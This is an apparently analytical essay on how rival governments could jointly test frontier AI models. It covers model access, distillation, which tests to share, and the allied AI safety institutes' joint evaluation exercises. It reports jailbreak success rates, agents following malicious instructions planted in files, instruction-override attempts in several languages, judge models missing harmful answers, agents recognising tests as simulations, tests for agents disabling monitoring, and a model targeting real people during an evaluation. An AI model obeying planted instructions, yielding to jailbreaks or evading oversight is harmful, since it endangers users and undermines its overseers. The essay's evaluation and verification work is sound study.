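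Even a willing developer might not be able to provide access. The military-intelligence rule that the Commerce Department extended to the whole world in June was written with countries like China in mind, and an institute with links to the Chinese state would be an obvious target for it. The White House may also want a say. In July, according to TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government would have to approve the lists of partners who get the most advanced models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called companies' participation voluntary. Even if approval isn't required, American companies are unlikely to give Beijing access to an unreleased model without asking the government first.

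On 8 September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. China denied the accusation. Even if the accusation is wrong, it makes access politically difficult, because an American official who let Chinese testers use a model would have to explain why they would not use that access for distillation.

Accidents during testing are another difficulty. When Mythos 5 targeted real people during the British evaluation in July, an allied institute could investigate and publish its findings. If a Chinese state laboratory had been running the model and the targets had been American, US officials would have struggled to tell a runaway test from a deliberate attack, and a Chinese denial would have done little to convince them.

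China would have its own reasons to refuse American testers, though where it would draw the line is guesswork. It would probably resist any access to training records, because these could reveal whether a developer had trained on Claude's answers or used chips that American export rules forbid. Even a company that had done neither would be handing over trade secrets. China has also required licences to export some AI technologies since 2020.

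Chinese developers would also worry about who else might read the results. US AISI and UK AISI openly state that experts from the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency reviewed transcripts of o1's attempts at hacking challenges. A Chinese company would have to assume that the same people would study its model for weaknesses. It could agree more easily to a test that took place on its own premises, covered a model it was about to release anyway, and included no questions about Chinese politics.

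### How much could a tester copy?

The o1 report gives enough detail to estimate roughly how much model output a tester takes away. The American institute gave the model 40 hacking challenges and ten attempts at each, or 400 attempts in all. An attempt ended when the model submitted the right answer or had produced 100 messages. If each message is one call to the model, a full run would take at most 40,000 calls.

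The real number was lower, because successful attempts could end early. o1 succeeded in 35% of attempts, or about 140, and these used at most 14,000 calls. The other 260 or so ran to the limit and used about 26,000. One run therefore took between 26,000 and 40,000 calls. The institute ran the full set twice, so the total was 52,000 to 80,000 calls if both runs had similar success rates.

The British institute had 47 hacking challenges and also counted success over ten attempts. With the same limit of 100 messages per attempt and two full runs, it would have added at most 94,000 calls, bringing the total for the hacking tests to at most 174,000. With a generous allowance for the biology and software tests, the whole joint test might have used 300,000 calls.

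In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 13 million to MiniMax. The estimated 300,000 calls in a joint test are about 9% of Moonshot's alleged total and 2% of MiniMax's, but twice DeepSeek's. A joint test could therefore be large enough to matter.

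The risk that testers could copy a model depends more on what they ask than on how often they ask. All of the American institute's calls on hacking concerned the same 40 problems, and within one attempt each call builds on those before it. Copying a model requires varied questions, chosen to bring out the skills that the copy should learn. Rival testers could swap their hacking challenges for such questions, but the model would run on the developer's computers, where staff can see every prompt. The two sides could also agree in advance on the tasks and a maximum number of calls.

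Under those terms, distilling the model through the interface looks like a minor risk. The risk grows if the developer reveals the model's full reasoning, because a copy can then be trained on how the model reaches its answers as well as on the answers themselves. A tester who was given the closed weights would already have the model and wouldn't need to distill it.

The risk of misuse in such tests probably depends more on what the testers target than on how many calls they make. Even a few thousand calls to a model with its classifiers off could do real damage if the testers used it to attack a bank's software instead of a practice target.

 

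Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers already help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries, so both governments know how useful such a model is as a weapon. For a joint test, the developer would have to run the model in a sealed environment with no internet access. The visiting testers would bring their tasks and leave with transcripts.

### Putting an evaluator inside the laboratory

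Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a closer form of access in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), with outside evaluators working inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

An evaluator inside the company could see models that are still in training or that only staff use. This would matter a great deal if the United States and China had agreed to pause training, because a company could submit a well-behaved model for testing while it kept training another. Testers who had only an interface to the submitted model would not know about the other one.

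A Chinese official would probably not be allowed into that role at Anthropic, since in June Washington barred even the company's own foreign employees from two of its models. Each country could instead admit evaluators of its own nationality, or from a third country such as Singapore, and let the rival's institute ask them questions. The rival would then depend on people it had not chosen, so each government would probably want a veto over the other's appointments.

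Evaluators from a third country might still need an American licence. The Commerce Department exempted particular organisations and their foreign staff in its letter of 26 June, and it could presumably exempt a few named evaluators for a single test in the same way.

### Testing Chinese models without asking

None of this bargaining is necessary when the weights are public. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models in 2025 without needing the company's consent, and in July 2026 UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

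In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of the DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best American model did better on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and hacking. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their working material.

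These large differences are useful to anyone deciding whether to build on DeepSeek, but they do not show that the company planted a backdoor or meant its models to be unsafe. Three of the four American models were closed, so their developers can add protections that a downloaded model lacks. The fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open-weight like DeepSeek's models. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which is reasonable for an American agency to study, but Beijing would not accept it as a safety test.

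Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the findings easier for China to dismiss by announcing them as proof of American dominance and warning against relying on foreign AI. Anthropic and OpenAI saw the institutes' initial findings before releasing their models in 2024, but there is no sign that DeepSeek had a similar chance to point out mistakes.

Chinese institutes can examine American open-weight models such as gpt-oss and Llama 3.1 in the same way, but the strongest American models are closed, and Chinese testers cannot get an ordinary account for Claude. American testers can already study some of China's best models in depth without making diplomatic concessions. The US government therefore has little reason to trade access to a closed model for access to Chinese models it can download, and the Chinese government can fairly answer that its companies have already opened their models to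 inspection.

The imbalance may not last. Lee and Hedlin report that Chinese officials have talked with laboratories about restricting the release of the most advanced models. If they do restrict it, the American centre will lose its free access to those models. Each government would then have closed models that the other wanted to test, which would give both a reason to negotiate.

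## Deciding which tests and results to share

Testing a model gives away information about both the testers and the model. The questions show what the testers know about hacking or biology and which dangers worry them, and the answers show what the model can do and how someone could get past its safeguards. In 2024 the American and British institutes had to decide how much of this to share with each other, the developers and the public.

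### Public and private tests in 2024

The American institute relied on published benchmarks. For biology, it gave the models five of the eight parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical research. The questions cover, for example, what a DNA sequence encodes or why a laboratory procedure failed. For hacking, it used Cybench, whose 40 challenges come from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which people break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag.

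MLAgentBench tests a model's ability to develop AI through tasks that involve making another machine-learning model faster or more accurate. The institute used nine of the benchmark's 13 tasks. It also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards with HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The o1 exercise did not cover safeguards.

UK AISI used both public and private tests. Of its 47 hacking challenges, 15 came from a public competition and 32 were private tasks written by experts in offensive hacking. It also wrote a private set of 115 requests for help with crimes, in consultation with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Some of its software tests came from the private collection of METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. UK AISI would presumably have needed METR's permission to share those with another government.

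US AISI and UK AISI published the names of several of the private tasks, each with a difficulty rating and a one-line description. In one, the model has to poison a DNS cache, which means planting false address information so that people who type in a genuine web address reach the attacker's computer. Textbooks explain this attack, so the secret part is the particular practice network and the route to its flag.

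UK AISI had good reasons for using both public and private challenges. Public challenges come with records of how human contestants performed, which helped the institute's experts judge their difficulty. Private ones can imitate a specific kind of misuse that worries the government, and a model is less likely to have seen them in training.

### What the tests found

The table gives the main scores for both models. The figure after "±" is one standard error, which is roughly how much the average would typically change if the testers had drawn a different set of similar tasks. UK AISI showed the error bars for its hacking scores only in charts. The testers compared both models with earlier products from the same two companies, and compared o1 with the upgraded Claude as well.

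| Test | Material | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, share of attempts that succeeded | Public | 26.5% ± 6.6 | 25.8% ± 6.5 | 34.5% ± 7.1 | 29.8% ± 6.9 |
| MLAgentBench, where 100% is the best human result | Public | 57.3% ± 7.3 | 46.2% ± 5.3 | 47.7% ± 4.0 | 48.7% ± 6.9 |
| UK hacking tasks for technical non-experts, solved within ten attempts | Mixed | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
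| UK hacking tasks for apprentices, solved within ten attempts | Mixed | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| UK software engineering tasks | Mixed | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning tasks | Mixed | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

US AISI and UK AISI give both figures for o1 in the same report, 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results.

Many of the gaps are too small to mean much. Claude completed five of the 14 apprentice tasks (36%), and its predecessor completed four (29%). By the institutes' formula, the standard error on Claude's score is about 13 percentage points, nearly twice the gap.

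On Cybench, with ten attempts per challenge, o1 scored 45% (± 8.0) and the best comparison models scored 35% (± 7.6), so the error bars overlap. But o1 solved every challenge that any of the comparison models solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. It was clearly better on these 40 challenges, though the error bars mean that it might not have been better on another 40.

In biology, Claude did about as well as human experts at interpreting tables from research papers, slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it could use software tools, and worse on the other three parts. o1 seemed to match the experts only on tables, though it also matched them on cloning DNA when the testers asked each question 20 times and took its most frequent answer.

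The American institute also removed the answer choices from 200 of the sequence questions, and scores generally fell. This suggests the models had been getting some answers by eliminating wrong options. Some of o1's wrong answers were close, such as a length of 380 when the correct length was 379.

### Why private tasks matter

Contestants in hacking competitions often publish their solutions, so a model might find a flag because it has already read the solution. Its score would then overstate how well it could break into an unfamiliar system.

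UK AISI had both public and private challenges, so it could check whether Claude had memorised public solutions. Claude did slightly worse on the private challenges, which is consistent with some memorisation, but the evidence is weak because there were few tasks, the two sets differed in content, and the experts had not rated difficulty blind. US AISI and UK AISI took the small gap as some evidence that memorised answers did not explain their overall conclusions.

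Between rivals, the bigger danger is that a developer could deliberately train its model on a known test that it has to pass before resuming work. The model might then pass without behaving any better on anything else. At least some of the tasks used for verification therefore have to be new to the developer.

Keeping the tasks secret makes it harder for the tested side to accept a bad result. If American testers announced that a Chinese model had failed 12 of 32 secret tasks, Beijing would have to trust that the tasks were fair. Each side could instead write half of the tasks and, after the test, hand over a random sample of its half. To prove that it had not swapped any, it could publish a cryptographic hash of its tasks before the test, which is a short code computed from them that changes if anyone alters them.

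Using a secret task to test a model may also reveal the task to the model's developer. A developer's staff can see the prompts sent to a closed model, so an American institute that ran its best biology test on a closed Chinese model would give its developer the questions. Open-weight models avoid this problem.

Making weapons tests more precise would put more secrets at risk. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the ± 8.0 on o1's Cybench result would take about 160 challenges instead of 40. Adding 120 challenges to a public benchmark mostly adds expense, but adding 120 questions to a weapons test means writing more sensitive material and risking its disclosure.

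### Who saw the findings

UK AISI shared the most with its partner institute, giving its American colleagues two jailbreaks, one of which it had built for the previous version of Claude. When the institutes published their results, they withheld the details and used labels such as "Attack 1B".

The older Claude complied with 98.7% of the HarmBench requests under the British attack. When UK AISI used the same attack on the upgraded model, the new Claude complied with 77.8% of the requests on a single attempt and with 97.8% at least once in five attempts. A fairly simple attack on agents raised compliance with another set of harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%. Anyone with the exact wording could have used these attacks on a product with many customers, and the first attack might have kept working on later versions.

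The developers saw the results next and had a chance to fix problems before release. The public saw them only when the institutes published their report in November 2024, after Anthropic had released the upgraded Claude on 22 October.

UK AISI left its biology findings out of both reports. It wrote that it was not publishing them "at this time" and gave no reason, though the obvious one is that they were sensitive. It is also not public whether the American institute or the developers saw them.

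The American institute did publish biology results, but they came from LAB-Bench, which anyone could run. It said it had tested practical research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons. Readers could therefore learn that Claude was good at interpreting DNA sequences, but even close allies did not publish an answer to the most important biological question, which was whether Claude could help someone make a weapon.

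The institutes also warned that the results are not "an indication of whether" a system is "safe or appropriate for release". The tests covered a few narrow fields, and the findings were preliminary. UK AISI had not comprehensively tested some relevant skills, such as manipulating people into giving up passwords, and none of its tasks required the skill of state hackers.

The report is evidence of how one version of Claude did on certain tasks with certain tools, so neither Anthropic nor a critic could honestly present it as proof that Claude was safe or dangerous. An inspection report for a pause agreement would also have to state whether the model met a condition that both governments had set in advance. The testers would then have to make the kind of judgement that the institutes avoided in 2024.

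### What a rival could learn

A hard test of weapons-related biology contains some of the knowledge it is meant to measure. Testers need the correct answers to mark it, and a detailed answer key could help someone build a weapon. The choice of questions also shows which steps a government's experts consider difficult.

Tests can improve models as well as measure them. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a developer could use an evaluation of offensive hacking to help train that ability. Capture-the-flag tasks are well suited to this because a computer can score them. The developer can have its model attempt each challenge many times, then train it on the attempts that found the flag. With enough varied challenges, the model should also get better at ones it has never seen.

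Elicitation techniques can spread in a similar way. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved performance on many tasks and is now built into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. An institute that found an equally effective way to improve a model's hacking would be reluctant to explain it to a rival, even if sharing it made the joint test more accurate.

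The findings are sensitive for other reasons. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a study of which subjects Americans and Chinese could safely discuss in unofficial talks, separates the spread of knowledge about building powerful systems from the unintended disclosure of what a country's systems can already do. A rival could attack a weakness it learned about, or invest in ways around a strength. It might also take bolder hostile action if it became more certain about its opponent's abilities in general.

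This kind of disclosure can happen even if no scores are shared. Guest and Williams note that when others learn a developer has started testing for a particular danger, they may conclude that its models are close to posing it. They might be wrong, since a careful developer tests early. But if a Chinese delegation suddenly asked for tests of whether models can copy themselves, the Americans would wonder whether Chinese models had shown signs of doing so.

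Disclosure can also be useful. Governments sometimes reveal military abilities on purpose to reduce fear of a surprise attack, and a country that has paused training wants its rival to know. How disclosure affects a race to build more powerful AI is less clear. Guest and Williams compare two formal models of such races. In the earlier model, more information about rivals makes the race more dangerous. In the later one, this happens only when a small lead greatly raises a competitor's chance of winning.

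### Which subjects carry the least risk

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of research by four risks of cooperation. Cooperation might speed up dangerous AI progress everywhere, or it might help the rival in particular to catch up. It might also expose secrets unrelated to AI, such as weak points in a country's infrastructure. Finally, it might give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

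| Research area | Speeds up AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

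Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They are best suited to sharing because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification methods check claims, such as how much computing power went into training a model. They usually confirm something the model's owner has already stated, so they need not reveal much new information. However, an inspector visiting a data centre might notice how its security works, and a rival might build a flaw into the method so it could cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in the open and paying people who find flaws.

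Evaluations are riskier to share, mainly because tests on weapons or hacking require specialist knowledge. A joint test adds to the risk if it gives the rival access to the model itself, although Bucknall and colleagues think any misuse is unlikely to go completely unnoticed.

The researchers call the ranking preliminary, and it rates only the risks of each area, not the benefits. Protocols may look so safe partly because they reveal so little about any particular model. The researchers rate no risk above "moderate", and they say governments need not avoid evaluations or infrastructure just because these are harder.

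They propose that rivals could work together on tests for false or biased content, since these need no military secrets. This would probably be harder than it looks, because the United States and China disagree about what counts as bias. An American test for Communist Party narratives has already shown how political such a measurement can become. Tests of mathematical reasoning, or of whether an agent deletes files it was told to keep, would cause fewer arguments.

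RAND is more cautious and suggests avoiding technical subjects altogether. It favours talks about risk management, incident reporting, red lines (limits that no model should cross) and how to run a safety institute. The United States might learn something about incident reporting, because all of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

The case for this caution is that much safety technology also makes AI more useful. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers that rate higher. The technique can make a model more careful, but it can also make it follow Communist Party ideology. Research into the inner workings of models has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would particularly help Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips. If AI were safer, the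 Chinese military might also be tempted to use it in more dangerous settings.

RAND partly accepts the objection that China's researchers will discover most of these things themselves, but argues that even a lead of a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up.

That reply is strongest for training methods and elicitation. It is much weaker for the tests that the American institute used in 2024, since Chinese laboratories could already download them. The recommended subjects are also hard to discuss for long without technical detail. If both governments agreed that no model may help an amateur make a dangerous virus, they would need a test of whether a model could give that help, and they would again face difficult questions about what to share.

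RAND also does not recommend avoiding contact with China. During the Cold War, the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Earlier contact between experts helped make this possible, while a lack of contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. Careful conversations now might therefore make closer technical work easier later.

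### What could be shared

These arguments suggest roughly the division below for individual tests. "Method only" means that the institutes exchange a description of the skill being tested, the number and difficulty of the tasks, the marking rules and perhaps a harmless example, but keep the tasks and solutions to themselves.

| Material | How much to share | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published benchmarks in maths, languages, science or hacking | In full | Anyone can already get them |
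| Statistical methods and report templates | In full | They make results easier to compare and contain nothing dangerous |
| Old private tasks that every strong model now solves | In full, unless they contain weapons knowledge or real software flaws | They are useful as examples and no longer separate good models from weak ones |
| Tests of whether an agent disobeys or evades oversight | Method only before the test, with a sample of tasks afterwards | They need no weapons knowledge, but a developer could train a model to pass them |
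| Private hacking tasks of moderate difficulty | Method only | The techniques are well known, but the tasks could serve as training material |
| Jailbreak tests | Method and success rates only | The rates show how strong the safeguards are, while the prompts would help people break them |
| Hard questions about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Not at all | The answers are themselves weapons knowledge |
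| Hacking tasks based on unknown flaws in real software | Not at all | The rival could attack the same software |
| Elicitation that greatly improves a dangerous skill | Not at all | The rival could apply it to its own models at once |

The row on disobedience and oversight matters most for a pause agreement. Guest and Williams's lower-risk subjects include the technical details of testing for skills that would help a misaligned AI system escape oversight. Testers can look for such behaviour by placing an AI agent in a fictional company with ordinary files and emails. If the agent switches off a monitoring program that the testers told it to leave alone, both governments can understand what went wrong without learning anything about viruses.

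The description of the method still has to be specific. The other side would learn almost nothing from "We tested for hacking." The 2024 reports are a reasonable model. UK AISI defined an apprentice as someone with one to three years of professional experience, described some of its test tasks, and gave the number of attempts. A foreign expert could judge from this whether the test was roughly sensible without being able to copy it.

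### Would the remaining tests settle anything?

The most serious objection to this division is that it holds back the best evidence. Most of the tests that rivals could share in full are ones that strong models can easily pass or may have memorised. If a Chinese model did badly on LAB-Bench, American officials would still rightly want to know whether it could help build a biological weapon, because LAB-Bench was not designed to measure that.

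To keep more of the evidence, each government could run secret questions on the other's model and report only whether the score exceeded an agreed limit. The tested government would have to trust the result, and if the model were closed, the questions might leak to its developer. Secure computing environments could in principle hide the tasks from the developer and the model from the testers. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations that such environments can keep test data private, but these are far from something two hostile governments would rely on.

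A harmless substitute for the dangerous task might be easier to agree on. UK AISI's AgentHarm, which it used on Claude, gives an agent fake tools, such as an imitation search engine, and asks it to carry out a crime. Nobody can commit a real fraud with the results. The fake tools make the tasks easier than real ones, so AgentHarm measures willingness better than skill. To measure skill, the institutes could agree on a safe laboratory problem that needs reasoning similar to the dangerous task. Each could then check privately whether scores on the safe problem predict scores on its own secret test. The substitute would be worth using only if both institutes found that it predicted those scores.

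The objection is much weaker when the two sides want to verify alignment. Testers can use tasks that reveal no military secrets to check whether an agent obeys its instructions, provided the developer doesn't see the tasks beforehand. For biological weapons and advanced hacking, the two governments would probably have to share only the verdict or use a substitute test, and neither would convince an official who already suspected the other side of cheating.

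## Running the tests and explaining differences

Two honest teams can get different scores even when the test is public and anyone can download the model. The allied institutes found this in their first joint exercise, which included grade-school maths problems.

### One model, three scores

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. Their technical experts met weekly. They used two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and UK AISI's Inspect, partly to learn how to make the two work together. Each team also recorded its settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

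The benchmarks were GSM8K, SQuAD2.0 and MMMLU. GSM8K consists of maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, so testers can see whether the model makes up an answer. MMMLU asks general-knowledge questions in fourteen languages, and only the American institute ran it. The table gives the results for GSM8K and SQuAD2.0.

| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | How the team prompted the model on SQuAD2.0 |
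|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 | Four solved examples, basic instructions, no written reasoning |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions, no written reasoning |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, written reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight solved problems and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 percentage points below the American one.

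Chance cannot explain a gap that large. The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions, which is 1,319 for the GSM8K test. For the American score this is √(0.964 × 0.036 / 1,319), or 0.51 percentage points, which matches the published ± 0.5. For Singapore's first score it is 0.83. Treating the two runs as independent gives a standard error for the gap of √(0.51² + 0.83²), or 0.97, so the gap is 6.7 standard errors wide. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than once in a billion comparisons. Both teams used the same questions, which if anything makes chance an even less likely explanation.

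The scores differed because the teams' programs differed in how they picked the final answer out of the model's text and in how much text they let the model write. For example, a program set to find a bare number at the end may reject "18 dollars in total", and a model that reaches its length limit halfway through a calculation never gives an answer. Once the institutes had aligned these settings, Singapore's score for the same model rose to 96.2%, a net gain of about 83 correct answers.

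To find the cause, the three institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. The code contains the length limit and the rule for finding the answer. The logs list which questions each team marked wrong, so the teams can find the ones they disagree on. The transcripts show whether the model reached the right number on those questions.

The gap was smaller, but the British score was still 1.6 points below the American one. A difference that large, about two standard errors, would happen by chance roughly one time in 20. The British team had used different solved examples, which may explain the difference. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes called the results aligned, which was reasonable given that nothing depended on the exercise.

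### What a suspicious partner would have concluded

Suppose two rivals had agreed to restrict any model that scored above 95%. The developer's country reports 89.9%, its rival reports 96.4%, and neither shows the other its code or transcripts.

The rival's statisticians would do the calculation above and rule out chance. They would probably suspect that the other institute had prompted the model badly on purpose, tested a weaker version or made up the number. The developer's country could answer that the rival had invented a high score to hold back a competitor. Both accusations would fit the figures but be wrong. A larger test would make matters worse, because its smaller standard errors would make the innocent explanation, chance, look even less plausible.

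The SQuAD2.0 results are harder to deal with because there was no fault to find. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model included. If the correct answer is "Treaty of Paris" and the model writes "Treaty of Paris in 1783", recall is 100% but precision is 60%, so the F1 score is 75%. Telling the model to answer as briefly as possible can therefore raise the score without improving its understanding of the passage.

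If the pass mark had been 80, Llama 3.1 would have passed in the American test and failed in the other two. The American score is nine standard errors above 80 and the British score is almost 17 standard errors below it, so both results would have looked reliable, even though the standard error does not account for the choice of prompt.

The three institutes discussed the advantages of each way of prompting and reported the range of results instead of choosing one method. Rivals would need to choose, and their choice should depend on the purpose of the limit they agree on. If an agreement caps a dangerous ability, the highest score any competent team can get should count, because a criminal would also look for the best prompt. If it requires a model to obey its instructions, the testers should look for the conditions in which the model obeys least.

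### Ten languages and human graders

On MMMLU, Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The American team had written its solved examples in English for every language, which may have contributed to the difference. In the second exercise, which the Network published in February 2025, native speakers were in charge of most of the languages.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes divided the work. Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, with up to 699 prompts in each. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override the model's instructions. The institutes newly translated more than 6,000 prompts, often by correcting a machine translation. Singapore then sent the answers to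 the other countries for marking. Canada marked those in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, Kenya those in Kiswahili, and Australia those in Mandarin. Japan and Australia also repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems, to see whether the hardware and software running the model affected the results.

A third model, the "judge", marked every answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and people then checked its verdicts. When a person disagreed with the judge, the person's verdict counted. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Both models were usually a little safer in English. They were weakest against attempts to override their instructions. In Japan's own test, such attempts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

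The judge was much less reliable in some languages than in others. Its verdicts differed from the human ones in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but in no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. In one French test, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It refused to reveal the password but added that it was not "Delta012", and the judge ruled that it had kept the secret.

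Japan's detailed figures show why a high rate of agreement can be misleading. Human graders found 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, and the judge missed 40 of them. It never rejected an answer that the humans had accepted, so it still agreed with them on acceptability in 360 cases, or 90%. For the other model, it agreed in 95% of cases but missed 19 of 30 harmful answers. Inspectors should therefore check how many violations a judge misses, because when most answers are harmless, a judge can miss many violations and still have a high overall rate of agreement.

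Human graders disagreed too. One prompt asked how a rogue agent had learned to disable copyright enforcement. The French and English answers were similar, but the French grader thought the details were specific enough to act on and the English grader did not. The Canadian team pointed out that some requests for T. S. Eliot's poetry no longer tested anything in Canada, where his copyright had expired. American and Chinese graders would have more such disagreements, since their countries' laws differ more. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the differences between English and other languages to what the models wrote rather than how graders marked it.

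Graders could also see which model had produced each answer and what the judge had decided, and the Japanese team recommended hiding both in future.

Vij and colleagues also caution that most results come from a single run, that two models cannot represent the whole field, and that many languages had only one or a few graders. Some answers were hard to grade. One model replied to half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, and both produced some nonsense in Telugu. The institutes added a "not applicable" category for such cases after grading had begun, which allies could do without anyone suspecting manipulation.

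### Testing agents

The Network published its third exercise in Vancouver on 17 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The exercise tested agents. This gave the institutes more to disagree about, because two teams testing an agent also have to agree on the tools, the practice environment and the rules for judging a long series of actions.

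Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on its two strands in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. The table compares both strands with the language exercise.

| | Second exercise: languages | Third exercise: leaks and fraud | Third exercise: cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | A (closed) and B (open), anonymous | E and F (both open), anonymous |
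| Tests | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language | 119 hacking tasks |
| Languages compared | 10 | 9 | None |
| Who ran the main tests | Singapore | Singapore | UK, EU and Australia |
| Who marked the results | Native speakers and one judge model | Native speakers and two judge models | A computer checked for the flag |
| Main result | 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable | A passed 46% of tasks on average, B 23% | About 68% and 57% success on the easier benchmark, 11% and 8% on the harder one |

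In the strand on leaks and fraud, some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. A third group was innocent but easy to handle unsafely, such as a request to send private information to someone who shared a name with another contact. All the tools were simulated, so the agent could not cause harm outside the test.

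An agent failed if it helped with fraud, refused an innocent task, or could not work out how to use the tools, so the low pass rates do not measure danger alone. Canada's graders found that both models often finished a harmful task in English but only part of it in Farsi, apparently because they struggled with the translated tools. The graders expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at it. The French team considered a single pass rate across all three groups of tasks almost impossible to interpret.

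According to Seah and colleagues' summary, the two judge models disagreed with the human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases. In one task the agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified this as innocent. They were usually more lenient than the human graders, but stricter in Mandarin. This time the institutes kept the judges' verdicts off the main marking sheet, as the Japanese team had suggested, though graders could still consult them.

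A few agents also identified the situation as artificial. One created a false identity as requested and then warned people to use "such simulations" responsibly. The testers found at least two such cases in English for one model and five for the other. The results are also imprecise because there were only 156 tasks per language. The standard error on a pass rate of 46% is about 4 percentage points, and a difference of 2 points amounts to three tasks.

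The cybersecurity strand was closer to a controlled experiment. Britain led it, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. The testers gave each agent ten attempts at every task in two public benchmarks, Cybench and the easier Intercode, and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), made almost no difference. Model E reached the smaller limit in 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but mostly by repeating itself.

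Faults in the practice environments caused some of the agents' failures. A keyword search found signs of such a fault in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four failures out of ten. In another task, the agents could not download a file they needed, and both failed all ten attempts. Seah and colleagues note that a better agent could have worked around most of these problems, but that the scores may still underestimate the models. Under an agreement that capped hacking ability, each such fault would help a model pass by lowering its score.

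The report also contains an error. In the statistical analysis, Model E got worse as the temperature rose while Model F barely changed, but the list of key findings swaps the two models. The detailed results confirm the statistical analysis, since Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. Allies can correct a slip like this, but a hostile government would quote whichever version suited it, which is one more reason to publish the data along with the conclusions.

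Seah and colleagues warn that the hacking results cover only two open models, that the uncertainty is wide despite ten attempts per task, and that the models used to scan the transcripts missed problems and reported false ones.

### What the Network agreed in 2026

The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published what they agreed on the following February. UK AISI lists eight points of consensus. Evaluators should:

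- decide before a test what it is for
- describe their methods so that others can repeat it
- choose settings that fit the purpose, whether that is best-case or everyday performance
- check the quality of the results, for instance by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them
- state the uncertainty and make test conditions realistic
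- consider different languages and cultures

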